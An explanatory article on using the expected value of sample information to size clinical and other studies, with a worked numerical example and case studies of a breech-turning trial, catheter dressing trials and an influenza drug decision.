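# Expected value of sample information for sizing studies and AI evaluations

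## How the worth of a study is computed before it is run

The expected value of sample information (EVSI), a quantity from statistical decision theory, measures how much a study of a given size and design should improve a decision, on average, before anyone has seen the data. It is expressed in dollars, or whatever unit the decision-maker uses, so an analyst can compare it with the cost of the study and look for the size that leaves the largest surplus. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Much of the later literature comes from health economics, where officials have to decide on incomplete evidence whether to pay for a treatment. The same arithmetic applies to a company's choice between two web pages, or to a test of an AI model if somebody's decision about that model depends on the result.

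### Sizing a study by its power

Most studies get their size from a power calculation instead. The planner starts from a null hypothesis, usually that a new treatment does no better than the old one, and rejects it if the data would be surprising enough were it true. A type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, so that a useless treatment looks useful. A type II error is the failure to reject a false one. Power is the probability that the study finds a statistically significant effect if the true effect has a stated size, which makes it one minus the type II error rate. For a trial with two arms (the groups under comparison) of n people each, Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, a paper on marketing experiments, give the standard formula:

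n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2σ² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome from person to person, and d is the difference the planner wants to be able to detect. Both z₁ and z₂ are quantiles of the standard normal distribution. For a two-sided type I error rate of 5%, z₁ is 1.96, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%.

Those percentages are conventions. The 1999 guideline of the International Conference on Harmonisation, which sets standards for drug trials, puts the usual type I rate at 5% or less and the usual type II rate at 10% to 20%. Manski and Tetenov (2015) quote it at length before criticising it in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*. *Biostatistics for Evidence‐Based Medicine*, a review for clinicians from October 2026, still describes a 5% type I rate and 80% or 90% power as the figures most clinical studies use.

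The formula has no term for how much harm a mistake does. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, objects that testing theory gives no reason to tolerate a much higher rate of type II than type I errors, and that a given error rate ought to be less acceptable when more of the patient's welfare depends on the choice. The formula also ignores the number of people affected, as Jackson and Jaki (2023) observe in *An Alternative to Traditional Sample Size Determination for Small Patient Populations*. It returns the same n for a disease with five hundred patients as for one with five million, and for a rare disease it can require more patients than exist.

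Conventional sample size calculations also leave out cost. A study's value climbs steeply with sample size at first and then flattens, with no threshold at which it jumps. Bacchetti (2010) argues in *Current sample size conventions* that ignoring cost would make sense only if there were such a threshold, so that a trial with 79% power were nearly worthless and one with 80% were sound. Bacchetti also doubts that anyone can say which sample size gives 80% power. Halving d or doubling the assumed σ quadruples the required sample. Bacchetti cites an audit of trials in four leading medical journals, which found that errors in the assumed σ made more than half of the sample sizes wrong by a factor of more than two, and about a quarter by a factor of more than five.

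A significance test gives no guidance on which option to choose when the result is not significant. Feit and Berman add that a type I error may do no harm, because if two treatments are equally good and switching has no downside, it does not matter which one people get. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* concludes, as many health economists do, that the choice should rest on which option has the higher mean net benefit, whether or not the difference is significant. If decision-makers will choose that way, it is odd to size the study as though they would rely on a p-value.

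### Putting a price on knowing more

An EVSI calculation starts from a decision. A decision-maker must choose among actions d, and how good each one is depends on an unknown quantity θ, such as the average effect of a drug. The prior is the probability distribution that describes the decision-maker's beliefs about θ before the study. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the study's data X to give the posterior.

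Net benefit, NB(d, θ), is the value of action d minus its cost, with both measured in the same unit. Health economists usually compute it by multiplying a treatment's effect on health by λ, the amount the payer will pay for one unit of health, and subtracting the treatment's cost. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises Britain's health service on what to fund, uses a λ of around £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021, *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*). The break-even point is the value of θ at which two actions have the same net benefit.

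A decision-maker who has to act today and cares only about the average outcome takes the action with the highest expected net benefit, which is max_d E[NB(d, θ)]. The other quantities measure improvements on that figure.

EVPI = E[max_d NB(d, θ)] − max_d E[NB(d, θ)]

EVSI = E_X[max_d E[NB(d, θ) | X]] − max_d E[NB(d, θ)]

ENBS = EVSI − cost of the study

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from learning θ exactly before choosing. Its first term takes the maximum inside the expectation because a person who knew θ could pick the best action for each value of θ. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) replaces exact knowledge of θ with a data set X and averages over all the data sets the study might produce. The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS), which some authors call expected net gain, is EVSI minus the cost of the study.

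Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, credit Raiffa and Schlaifer with these concepts and define them as reductions in loss, which is equivalent. They also note that EVPI is an upper bound on the value of any study. EVPI is far easier to compute than EVSI, so it makes a good first screen. If it is smaller than the cost of the cheapest possible study, no study is worth running at any sample size.

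Raiffa and Schlaifer called this procedure preposterior analysis because it averages over posteriors that do not exist yet. It can be repeated during a study. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) defines EVSI for the next batch of patients in a trial that is already running. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* (Dymock, Marsh and colleagues, 2026) builds a design on that idea, in which recruitment continues as long as the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) for the next batch is positive.

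### One decision, worked through

In this illustration, whose figures are all assumed, a health service must decide whether to adopt a new treatment. The decision affects 10,000 future patients, not counting those in the trial. The gain from adopting, net of cost, has a normal prior with a mean of $100 per person and a standard deviation of $400. Outcomes, in the same dollars, vary between individuals with a standard deviation of $4,000. A trial costs $100,000 to set up plus $500 per participant.

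The best action now is to adopt the treatment, which has an expected gain of $100 × 10,000, or $1 million. Under this prior, the treatment still has a 40% chance of doing net harm. The EVPI is about $1.15 million, so a trial could be worth running.

The next step is to simulate a trial, say with 200 people in each arm. The computer draws a true gain from the prior, say −$150, and then draws a result that such a trial might report. With 200 people per arm, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 4,000² / 200), or $400, so the reported figure can easily be far from the true gain. Suppose it is −$350. The prior also has a standard deviation of $400, so the prior and the data get equal weight, and the posterior mean is halfway between the prior mean of $100 and the reported −$350, at −$125. The service would now reject the treatment. By its updated beliefs, this avoids a loss of $125 per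 person, or $1.25 million over the 10,000 people.

In another round, the true gain is $300 and the trial reports $40. The posterior mean is $70, so the service adopts the treatment, as it would have without the trial, and the trial gains it nothing. After many thousands of rounds, the average gain settles at about $698,000, which is the EVSI of a trial of this size. The trial costs $100,000 plus 400 × $500, or $300,000, which leaves an ENBS of $398,000.

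Rounds of the second kind add nothing, however much they narrow the uncertainty. The posterior mean, averaged over all possible data sets, equals the prior mean. If every possible result left the service adopting the treatment, its expected gain with the trial would therefore be $100 per person, the same as without it. All the value comes from results that move the posterior mean across the break-even point, which is zero here. If the prior mean had been $1,600 instead of $100, with the same standard deviation, the break-even point would lie four standard deviations below the mean, and even perfect information would be worth only about $29 in total. A trial could still greatly reduce the uncertainty, but it would be very unlikely to change the service's decision.

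The same study can therefore have different values, depending on who will act on it. A surveillance agency whose only task is to publish an estimate gains from every observation, because its "action" is the number it reports and more data move that number closer to the truth. Jackson and colleagues treat estimates of HIV prevalence this way, so their EVSI is the expected reduction in variance. Someone choosing between two actions does not gain from every observation in this way.

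EVSI is proportional to the number of patients the decision will affect, so that number deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Vervaart (2024), in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, starts with the number of patients treated per year, discounts later years, and stops counting when new treatments or prices will have made the question obsolete. Analysts have put that point 5 to 15 years ahead. Patients treated while the trial runs can't benefit from its results, and if the health service withholds a promising treatment in the meantime, the gains they forgo should be subtracted from the trial's value.

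In the example, a trial with 250 people per arm has an ENBS of about $406,000 if it takes no time. If 2,000 of the 10,000 patients need treatment before its results are available, the ENBS falls to about $255,000 if they receive the new treatment while the trial runs, or about $55,000 if they have to go without it.

### The formula for two actions

With two actions and normal distributions there is no need to simulate. Before the trial, its posterior mean is itself an unknown quantity, and it has a normal distribution with mean m, the prior mean's distance from break-even, and a standard deviation s. Writing σ₀ for the prior standard deviation and n for the number per arm,

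s = σ₀² / √(σ₀² + 2σ²/n)

A tiny trial has an s near zero, because its result would barely move anybody's beliefs. As n grows, s rises towards σ₀. After the trial the service adopts if the posterior mean is positive and otherwise gets nothing, so it can expect the average of the positive part of a normal variable. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, give that average, which goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer, as m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area to the left of a point. Subtracting what the service can expect today, which is m or zero, whichever is larger, and multiplying by the number of people N leaves

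EVSI = N · s · L(|m|/s), where L(u) = φ(u) − u(1 − Φ(u))

Setting s equal to σ₀ gives an EVPI of 10,000 × $400 × L(0.25), or $1.145 million. The formula gives the following results for the trial itself.

| People per arm | EVSI | Cost of trial | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $506,000 | $200,000 | $306,000 |
| 200 | $698,000 | $300,000 | $398,000 |
| 250 | $756,000 | $350,000 | $406,000 |
| 400 | $864,000 | $500,000 | $364,000 |
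| 1,000 | $1,011,000 | $1,100,000 | −$89,000 |

The best size is about 250 per arm. Any size from 200 to 300 per arm comes within $8,000 of the maximum value, so twenty participants more or fewer make little difference.

A planner who wanted 80% power to detect a difference of $500 would choose the bottom row, since 7.85 × 2 × 4,000² / 500² is about 1,000 per arm. That trial provides more information than any other in the table, but it costs more than the information is worth. The trial with 250 per arm has only 29% power to detect $500, and most reviewers would reject it. Dymock and colleagues argue that, in general, a trial dismissed by convention as underpowered may still be worth its cost. They also report that value-of-information analyses have so far mostly accompanied the ordinary sample size calculation without replacing it.

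These figures assume that the service will act on the posterior mean. If it instead requires statistical significance, a trial with 250 per arm must show a difference of about $700 before the treatment counts as better, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. On the prior above, that happens 13% of the time, and the expected gain is about $77 per person, compared with $100 from adopting the treatment today without a trial. So a trial of the best size, judged by a significance test, leaves patients worse off on average than no trial, even before counting the cost of the trial. Even with 1,000 per arm, the significance rule captures only about $520,000 of the $1,011,000. An organisation that intends to keep the 5% rule therefore has to compute its EVSI under that rule.

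The table shows the diminishing returns Bacchetti describes at larger sample sizes, where cutting the trial from 400 people per arm to 200 preserves 81% of its value. Cutting it from ten per arm to five reduces the value from about $55,000 to about $14,000, because the prior favours adoption and such a small sample can rarely overturn it. Bacchetti's claim that halving a sample always preserves more than half of its value therefore fails in this model at very small sizes, and the error is serious for studies with a handful of participants.

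The formula requires the gain to be roughly normally distributed. Lee and colleagues extended it to three actions and tested it on data from a trial of inhalers in 449 patients with chronic lung disease. With a quality-adjusted year valued at $50,000, the formula gave an EVPI of $1,019 per patient. Repeatedly resampling the trial's records, which does not assume normality, gave $976. The two methods agreed about as closely at other valuations. Lee and colleagues warn that results can mislead where the normal assumption fails, which is a real risk with rare events and small samples.

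Exact formulas exist for a few other cases. *A Closed-Form EVSI Expression for a Multinomial Data-Generating Process* (Fleischhacker, Fok and colleagues, 2023) lists those for yes-or-no outcomes, counts and normal data, most of them from Raiffa and Schlaifer, and adds one for multinomial data, where each outcome falls into one of several categories. Other cases are harder to calculate, and the paper quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley, who called the question of sample size "embarrassingly difficult to answer". Decision models with many uncertain inputs need simulation. Ades, Lu and Claxton (2004) developed methods for this in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations in Medical Decision Modeling*, and later analysts have made them much faster.

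### How the best size grows with the stakes

The normal formula also shows roughly how the ideal sample depends on what is at stake. Let n₀ be 2σ²/σ₀², the number of people per arm at which the data carry as much weight as the prior. In the example it is 200. Then s equals σ₀/√(1 + n₀/n), which for a large trial is close to σ₀(1 − n₀/2n). The derivative of EVSI with respect to s is simply N·φ(m/s). Putting the two together, the EVSI of a large trial falls short of the EVPI by about

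N · φ(m/σ₀) · σ₀ · n₀ / (2n)

and this shortfall halves whenever n doubles. Participants, at c dollars each, cost 2cn. The shortfall and the cost have the smallest sum where

n ≈ √( φ(m/σ₀) × n₀/4 × Nσ₀/c )

The last factor is the stakes (the number of people affected times the typical size of the uncertain gain) divided by the cost per participant. The best n grows with the square root of this factor, so the best trial is about twice as large if the decision affects four times as many people, and about half as large if each participant costs four times as much. The set-up cost affects whether to run a trial, but not its best size.

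For the example this rule gives 393 per arm, well above the true optimum of 250. The approximation assumes that the data far outweigh the prior, and at 250 per arm they do not. Subtracting three-quarters of n₀ mends most of the error and gives 243. Feit and Berman have an exact formula with the same correction in it:

n = √( N·n₀/4 + (¾n₀)² ) − ¾n₀

The square-root rule holds for a slightly different problem, in which the prior favours neither treatment, the N people include those in the test, and the only downside of testing is that some of them get the worse treatment. In *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016) proved that, for large populations, the best sample size grows with the square root of the population across a wide family of outcome distributions, not just the normal, including those for yes-or-no results and counts.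 They note that designers of real trials have very rarely used this approach.

If the new treatment affected 40,000 people instead of 10,000, the exact optimum would be 638 per arm, and the corrected rule gives 637. If it affected 2,500, the best trial would have about 66 per arm and would cost $166,000, more than its EVSI of $98,000. The service should then adopt the treatment without a trial, even though perfect information would be worth $286,000.

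Doubling the standard deviation of the outcome to $8,000 quadruples the sample size the power calculation gives, to about 4,000 per arm. The size with the highest ENBS barely moves, from 250 to about 263, because noisier data leave more uncertainty to resolve but each participant resolves less of it. The surplus drops from $406,000 to about $29,000, so a planner who quadruples the trial in response to noise spends more on a study that has become less worthwhile.

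### When nobody trusts the prior

The answer can be very sensitive to the prior. Suppose the prior standard deviation in the example is $200 instead of $400, so that the service is surer of a modest gain, and nothing else changes. The trial with 250 per arm is then worth about $78,000 but costs $350,000, and no other size is worth its cost. Two sensible people could easily disagree by that much about a new treatment, so an honest analyst has to report the result under both priors.

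Manski and Tetenov find the Bayesian approach compelling when there is a credible prior, but they doubt that there usually is one. Their alternative needs no prior. It requires a sample large enough that some decision rule keeps expected regret, the welfare lost by not choosing the best treatment, below a chosen level ε whatever the truth is. They suggest setting ε to the smallest difference that clinicians consider meaningful. Unlike a power calculation, this criterion accounts for the size of losses. However, the planner still has to choose ε by judgement, and the criterion does not include the cost per participant or the number of people who stand to benefit.

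A different result also needs no prior, but it does use the size of the population. *How Much to Experiment?* (2026) considers experiments whose subjects come from the population that will later receive the winning treatment. It shows that, under a normal approximation, the experiment size with the least regret never exceeds a third of that population, whatever the treatment effect and the noise. Any larger experiment does worse than one of exactly a third in every case. Below a third, no size is better than another in every case, so choosing a smaller size requires some belief about how large the effect is likely to be.

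## A trial of when to turn breech babies: choosing the number of patients

In 3% to 4% of full-term single pregnancies the baby lies bottom or feet first, and many of these breech pregnancies end in a caesarean section. In external cephalic version, a clinician tries to turn the baby head down by pressing on the mother's abdomen. Clinicians usually do this from 37 weeks, when about 40% of attempts fail. At 34 or 35 weeks the baby has more fluid around it and has not yet dropped into the pelvis, so turning should be easier, but handling the uterus that early might cause a premature birth.

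In a pilot trial of 232 women, turning breech babies early did modestly better than turning them later. *The Early External Cephalic Version (ECV) 2 Trial* (Hutton, Hannah and colleagues, 2011) reports a follow-up trial of 1,543 women, whose size was set by a power calculation. Andrew Willan, a statistician and co-author of the paper, also used the pilot data to work out which size would have had the largest expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS), so the two sizes can be compared with each other and with the trial's results.

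### Replacing the error rates

Willan and Pinto (2005), in *The value of information and optimal clinical trial design*, start from the idea that a trial comparing treatments in ordinary practice should help somebody choose between them. Fixed error rates fit that purpose badly because they ignore how much harm a mistake does. *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Design and Analysis of Randomized Clinical Trials* (Willan, 2014) illustrates this with two trials that allowed the same risk of a type I error, which here means wrongly declaring a winner. One compared two colours of laser for an eye disease, where that mistake means setting a dial differently. The other compared planned caesareans with vaginal births for breech babies, where it means needless surgery.

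Willan and Pinto replace the error rates with the incremental net benefit b, the new treatment's net benefit per patient minus the old one's. Their prior for b has an earlier trial's estimate as its mean and the square of that estimate's standard error as its variance. The normal formula for two actions then gives the EVSI at each sample size.

Eckermann and Willan (2007) extended the method in *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA*, and Eckermann (2017) gives the full breech calculation in *Health Economics from Theory to Practice*. In the pilot, 41 of 116 women in the early group avoided a caesarean, compared with 33 of 116 in the late group. Eckermann values an avoided caesarean at $1,000 and assumes that early and late turning are otherwise equal in effects and costs. The prior for b then has a mean of $68.97 per woman and a standard deviation of $61, so there is a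 13% chance that early turning is the worse choice.

The decision affects 50,000 American women a year for 20 years, or a million in all. A trial costs $500,000 to set up and $1,600 per participant. It recruits 500 women a year, 1% of those eligible, and needs another six months for follow-up and analysis. On these figures, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is about $3.9 million, so a trial could be worth its cost.

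### Adopt now, wait, or adopt and run a trial

The American health system can adopt early turning without more evidence, adopt it and run a trial at the same time, or continue late turning until a trial's results are available. Earlier analyses compared only the first two options and assumed that abandoning a treatment after adopting it costs nothing.

Waiting for trial results is very expensive. Recruiting two more participants, one per arm, takes about a day and a half, during which 200 women reach the point of decision. The two participants cost $3,200, and the 199 women who go without early turning lose an expected $69 each, or about $13,700 in total. Another 25,000 women reach that point during the six months of follow-up and analysis, at an expected loss of $1.7 million regardless of the trial's size. With 730 women per arm, Eckermann puts the total cost above $14.5 million, against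 an EVSI of about $2.5 million. Delaying the decision to run a trial is not worthwhile at any sample size, even on the unrealistic assumption that every eligible woman in the country takes part.

If the health system adopts early turning at once, only the participants in the late arm lose the $69. But reversing the policy after a bad result would mean withdrawing guidelines and retraining habits, which Eckermann prices at $2 million. That is $2.18 for each of the roughly 918,000 women still to come after a trial of the best size. The system would therefore keep early turning unless the posterior mean fell below −$2.18, since accepting a smaller loss costs less than reversing the policy. This lowers the EVSI, because some results that favour late turning no longer change the policy.

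Time lowers the EVSI as well. Analysts used to subtract only the trial's own participants from the population that benefits. In *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* (2008), Eckermann and Willan point out that everyone treated before the result arrives should come off too, inside the trial or outside it. With k patients a year, a horizon of T years, recruitment of a participants a year and τ years of follow-up and analysis, the number who can still benefit is

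k(T − τ − 2n/a)

The follow-up term reduces every trial's value by the same amount, while the recruitment term grows with n and so favours smaller trials. The first two rows of the table are illustrations calculated from Eckermann's inputs, and the other two are Eckermann's results.

| What the calculation includes | Best size per arm | ENBS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate adoption, with a result that takes no time | 345 | $736,000 |
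| The same, less the women treated before the result | 296 | $536,000 |
| The same, with $2 million to reverse the policy | 284 | $361,000 |
| Late turning for everyone outside the trial until the result | No trial | None |

At 284 per arm the EVSI is about $1.79 million, the direct cost $1.41 million and the loss to women in the late arm about $20,000. (Eckermann prints the EVSI as $1,798,882, but the printed costs and surplus add up to $1,789,828, so the printed EVSI is probably a misprint.) Any size from 122 to 530 per arm has a positive ENBS. If reversal cost more than about $5 million, the best course would be to adopt early turning and run no trial. A funder with a fixed budget and several good proposals might prefer a trial smaller than 284 per arm, because the return on each dollar of direct cost peaks at 29% with 220 per arm, compared with 26% at 284.

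Recruitment time also makes the square-root rule fail for large populations. In a larger population, more women go through pregnancy while the trial recruits, so the best trial size does not keep growing with the population. If the American population and the cost of reversal both grew without limit while recruitment stayed at 500 a year, the best size would level off at about 830 women per arm.

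The whole case for a trial now depends on women agreeing to be randomised when they could have early turning by asking for it. Eckermann concedes that patients usually would not agree if the new treatment is expected to be better for their health, but argues that this case is different because the benefit is mainly a saving to the health system. But Hutton and colleagues suspect that some women joined their trial for a chance of early turning, which was not generally available outside it. Those women would have had no reason to enrol if the health system had already adopted early turning.

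### One trial for three countries

Other countries can use what one country learns about when to turn breech babies. Eckermann and Willan (2009), in *Globally optimal trial design for local decision making*, therefore choose one trial for the United States, Britain and Australia together. Britain has 10,000 eligible women a year and Australia 3,000. Trials cost a quarter less in Australia, where an avoided caesarean is also worth less, at $750. The expected net gain, their name for ENBS, is $0.72 million with locally optimal designs and $1.14 million with one globally optimal trial. That trial has 372 women per arm, all in Australia.

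With these inputs, neither Britain nor Australia would run a trial alone. For British women, the EVSI stays below the $500,000 set-up cost however many participants the trial has. Both countries gain if someone else pays, which is the usual free-rider problem. A country that considers only its own patients will therefore spend too little on research, or nothing.

Recalculated from the published inputs, the American trial of 284 per arm has a surplus of $361,000 if only American women are counted. If British and Australian doctors also use the result, the surplus roughly doubles to $0.72 million. Running the same trial in Australia instead raises the surplus to about $1.08 million, and enlarging the trial to 372 per arm adds the last $60,000. Most of the reported rise from $0.72 million to $1.14 million is therefore the saving from a cheaper site.

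That saving depends on Australia recruiting 500 women a year, or one in six of those eligible. Hutton and colleagues recruited about 440 a year from 68 centres in 21 countries. The result from one country also has to apply in another, which is not guaranteed when the outcome is a caesarean, because hospitals differ so much in how readily they perform them.

Willan says a research funder must decide whom it is acting for before anyone can compute an EVSI. A provincial government or health insurer will find few trials worth paying for, while a charity with a worldwide remit will find many. A trial can also benefit people outside the population that pays for it. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research funded the larger breech trial, but women took part on six continents, in countries including Argentina, Estonia and Oman.

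### The trial that was run

The value-of-information papers came too late to affect the trial's design. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Early External Cephalic Version (ECV) 2 trial* (2005), has a submission date of April 2004, and recruitment began that December. Hutton and colleagues expected 65% of women in the late group to have a caesarean and wanted 80% power to detect a fall to 57%, which required 610 women per group. They added 20% because some babies in the early group would turn by themselves before the appointment. This gave a total of 1,460, or the 730 per arm in Eckermann's comparison. They later raised the total to 1,526.

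If the result serves only American women, 730 per arm is too many. On Eckermann's inputs, a trial of that size would cost about $557,000 more than its EVSI, even with immediate adoption. The size is defensible if the result serves a very large population, such as women worldwide, because the best size then approaches the ceiling of about 830. The power calculation that produced the figure of 730 does not take the number of women affected into account.

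Early turning reduced the share of babies who were not head down at birth, to 41.1% from 49.1% with late turning. The caesarean rate was also lower in the early group, at 52.0% against 56.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Preterm births were more common in the early group, at 6.5% against 4.4% (p = 0.07). Hutton and colleagues concluded that early turning "does not reduce the rate of caesarean section", but allowed in their discussion that the small reduction may be real.

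Someone who followed Eckermann's model would read the caesarean figures differently. Combining the trial with the pilot-based prior gives a posterior mean of about $44 per woman and a standard deviation of $23, so early turning has a 97% probability of being better. The EVPI for a million women has dropped to about $280,000, less than the cost of setting up another trial. On caesareans alone, they would conclude that the service should turn babies early without further trials.

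Preterm births undermine this conclusion. Pooling the trial with the pilot, Hutton and colleagues estimate that early turning prevents one caesarean for every 23 women and causes one additional late preterm birth for every 46, though both estimates are very uncertain. At $1,000 per caesarean, the advantage disappears if a preterm birth does more than about $2,000 of harm. A later cost study, *The Cost Implications in Ontario, Alberta, and British Columbia*, refers to a subsequent Cochrane review (a systematic pooling of trials) that also linked early turning with more preterm births.

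The model left out preterm birth by assuming that the two policies differed only in caesareans. It therefore made early turning look safer than anyone knew it to be, and it assigned no value to what the trial might reveal about prematurity, which Hutton and colleagues had named as their secondary outcome from the start. An EVSI calculation can only value information about quantities that the analyst includes in the net benefit, and here preterm birth could reverse the decision.

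### When doctors do not follow the result

All the figures so far assume that every doctor immediately does whatever has the higher expected net benefit. In practice, few clinicians were turning babies at 34 weeks because of a 232-woman pilot. Eckermann counts about $11.8 million against a delayed trial of 730 women per arm, for the women who miss early turning in the meantime. Most of those women would have missed it anyway, so most of that loss isn't due to the delay.

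Heath (2021), in *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation*, writes the adjusted value as

EVSI = E_X[ Σ_d m_d(X) · E[NB(d, θ) | X] ] − Σ_d m_d · E[NB(d, θ)]

where m_d is the share of patients who receive treatment d today and m_d(X) the share who would receive it after a study with data X. If everybody always gets the best treatment on current evidence, this reduces to the ordinary EVSI. Otherwise the adjustment can go in either direction, and what decides it is how m_d(X) responds to the data.

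Suppose that half of American doctors follow any official recommendation about breech babies and the other half keep turning babies late regardless of the evidence. The trial then affects the care of half as many women. With the other inputs unchanged, including the $2 million for reversal, no trial of any size is worth its cost.

In *Optimal clinical trial design using value of information methods with imperfect implementation* (2010), Willan and Eckermann assume instead that better evidence persuades more doctors. They report that this assumption has a "profound effect" on both the best trial size and the expected surplus. Willan's chapter works through a Canadian trial in which 288 patients with stomach complaints took omeprazole with or without two antibiotics. The antibiotics raised the success rate from 37% to 51% and lowered the average cost by $53. If a success is valued at $250,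 the prior mean net benefit of adding the antibiotics is $87 per patient, and there is an 88% probability that adding them is the better choice.

Willan assumes 80,000 patients a year for 20 years. If all of them join the trial until it is full and the result is available immediately, the best size is 463 per arm, with an ENBS of $1.3 million. If 1% of patients join and the result takes 15 months after the last patient enrols, the best size is zero. In those 15 months alone, the expected loss to patients who go without antibiotics is $8.7 million.

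Willan then changes the assumption about doctors so that none prescribe the antibiotics while the probability that they are better is below 75%, and all do once it passes 99%. Between those points, the share who prescribe them rises linearly with the posterior mean divided by its standard deviation. At a probability of 88%, only 31% of patients would get the antibiotics without a new trial. Delay costs less than a third as much as before, because most patients would not have received them anyway. A trial would also be expected to raise uptake to 70%. The best sample size rises from zero to 486 patients per arm, and the ENBS becomes $64.3 million.

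The same curve has the same effect on the breech question, as Eckermann's American figures illustrate when adoption is delayed until the result. Without a trial, 28% of women would get early turning. The best trial size rises from zero to about 400 women per arm, and the EVSI at that size is about $41 million, ten times the ordinary EVPI. The ordinary EVPI no longer limits the value of the study, because the study does more than improve the decision-maker's choice.

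Most of this value comes from persuading doctors of something the decision-maker already believes. In the stomach trial, raising uptake from 31% to 70% among the 1.4 million remaining patients would by itself be worth about $47 million. If a guideline or a visit from a pharmacist could achieve part of that increase using existing evidence, only the rest should be counted as value from the trial. Willan and Eckermann accept this and propose a way to value such campaigns. Eckermann still argues that imperfect uptake generally raises the value of research, since stronger evidence should improve practice. Eckermann also criticises analyses that find the opposite for neglecting what doctors would do without the study. That is right if evidence changes what doctors do, but Heath more carefully says that whether imperfect uptake raises or lowers the value depends on the model.

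Willan chose the 75% and 99% thresholds as an illustration, but the analysis depends heavily on them. Under the curve, 73% of women would get early turning after the larger breech trial if caesareans were the only outcome that mattered. But a doctor who read the published conclusion, that early turning does not reduce caesareans, would have had little reason to change practice. If doctors respond to statistical significance, uptake depends on whether the p-value is below 5%, and the trial's sample size has to account for that.

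## Catheter dressings and influenza treatment: choosing arms, follow-up and measurements

In the breech calculation, the trial had two arms and only its size varied. A planner also has to decide which treatments to compare, how long to follow participants and what to measure. The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) can guide those choices too, because it is in dollars for every design. The planner finds the best size for each candidate design and then picks the design with the highest ENBS.

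### Which dressings to compare

Patients in intensive care often have a thin tube, called a catheter, in an artery so that staff can monitor blood pressure and take blood samples. If the catheter slips out, blocks or becomes infected, staff have to replace it. *Novel technologies can provide effective dressing and securement for peripheral arterial catheters* (Reynolds, 2015) reports a pilot trial of four ways to hold the catheter in place, with 123 patients. Catheters failed in 6 of 30 patients with the usual polyurethane dressing, 5 of 31 with an adhesive securement device, 4 of 30 with a polyurethane dressing that had a reinforced border, and 2 of 32 with tissue glue. With so few patients, differences of that size can easily arise by chance (p = 0.43).

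*Value of information analysis optimizing future trial design from a pilot study* (Tuffaha, Reynolds and colleagues, 2014) used these data as the prior for a larger trial. It assigned a value of 100 Australian dollars (A$) to each catheter that lasted and subtracted the cost of materials and staff time. Glue had the highest expected net benefit, but only a 35% probability of being the best of the four. The decision would affect 125,000 intensive care patients in Queensland over five years, which put the EVPI at A$850,000. A trial would cost A$120,000 plus A$150 per patient.

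The best design kept all four arms, with 220 patients in each. Its ENBS was A$325,324, a return of 130% on a cost of about A$250,000. A three-arm trial without the securement device had a slightly higher return, 132%, but it cost less and its ENBS was lower, at about A$290,000 when calculated from the published costs and returns. Including the fourth arm adds A$33,000 to the cost and roughly twice that to the EVSI.

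Trials with more arms did not always have a higher EVSI. A three-arm trial of the usual dressing, the securement device and glue had a lower EVSI than a two-arm trial of the usual and bordered dressings, even though the two-arm trial left out glue, the current favourite. A trial can change the decision without measuring the favourite again if it shows that a rival is better than expected. Much of the uncertainty that mattered here evidently concerned the bordered dressing.

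Before this analysis, the investigators had planned on 388 patients per arm, based on a power calculation. On the published figures, going from 220 to 388 raises the EVSI by about A$65,000 and the cost by about A$108,000, so the ENBS falls to A$282,200. The best size stayed between 190 and 220 when Tuffaha and colleagues varied the value of a working catheter from A$50 to A$400. It rose to at most 250 when they assumed the dressings would stay in use for ten years instead of five. Under the square-root rule, doubling the population should raise the best size by about 40%, and they don't explain why the rise was smaller.

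Tuffaha and colleagues did not compare different lengths of follow-up, because a catheter's outcome is known within days. The choice matters more for a chronic disease. Longer follow-up gives a better estimate of the lasting effect, but it costs more and delays the decision. Eckermann and Willan's formula counts the patients who can still benefit, and each extra year of follow-up reduces that number by a full year's patients. An analyst can compute the ENBS at one, two and five years of follow-up, as for different numbers of arms.

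The large trial that followed tested the same four methods on catheters in veins, on ordinary wards. Its 2018 report, *Dressings and securements for the prevention of peripheral intravenous catheter failure*, gives the planned size as 388 per group plus 10% for dropouts, based on 90% power to detect a fall in failures from 40% to 30%. Tuffaha and colleagues quote the same sample size but attribute it to 95% power to detect a ten-point fall.

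Among 1,807 patients, failure rates ranged from 38% with glue to 43% with the usual dressing, and no difference was statistically significant. These rates are far above those in the pilot, so the result is weak evidence about whether the pilot was a good prior for arterial catheters. The dressings can still differ in net benefit. If a working catheter is valued at A$100, a fall of 4.5 percentage points in the failure rate is worth A$4.50 per patient plus the savings on replacements, and glue is the better choice if it costs less than that.

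### Which unknown to study

The catheter trial would have measured everything that mattered in the same patients, but often different studies can inform different parts of a decision. In *Dimensions of Design Space*, Conti and Claxton (2008) examined one such decision, about using the antiviral drug zanamivir for influenza in adults at high risk of complications. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence had recommended the drug for these patients in 2000, with restrictions.

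Their model has seven unknowns. Three describe the illness without zanamivir: the share of patients with flu-like symptoms who really have influenza, and the rates of complications and hospital admission. Three more are the drug's effects on complications, on admissions and on the number of days with symptoms. The last is how much a patient's quality of life improves when symptoms end sooner. On the evidence available in 2000, zanamivir cost about £51,700 for each quality-adjusted life year it added, so a payer should adopt the drug only if it values such a year at more than that. The decision affects 136,000 patients a year for seven years.

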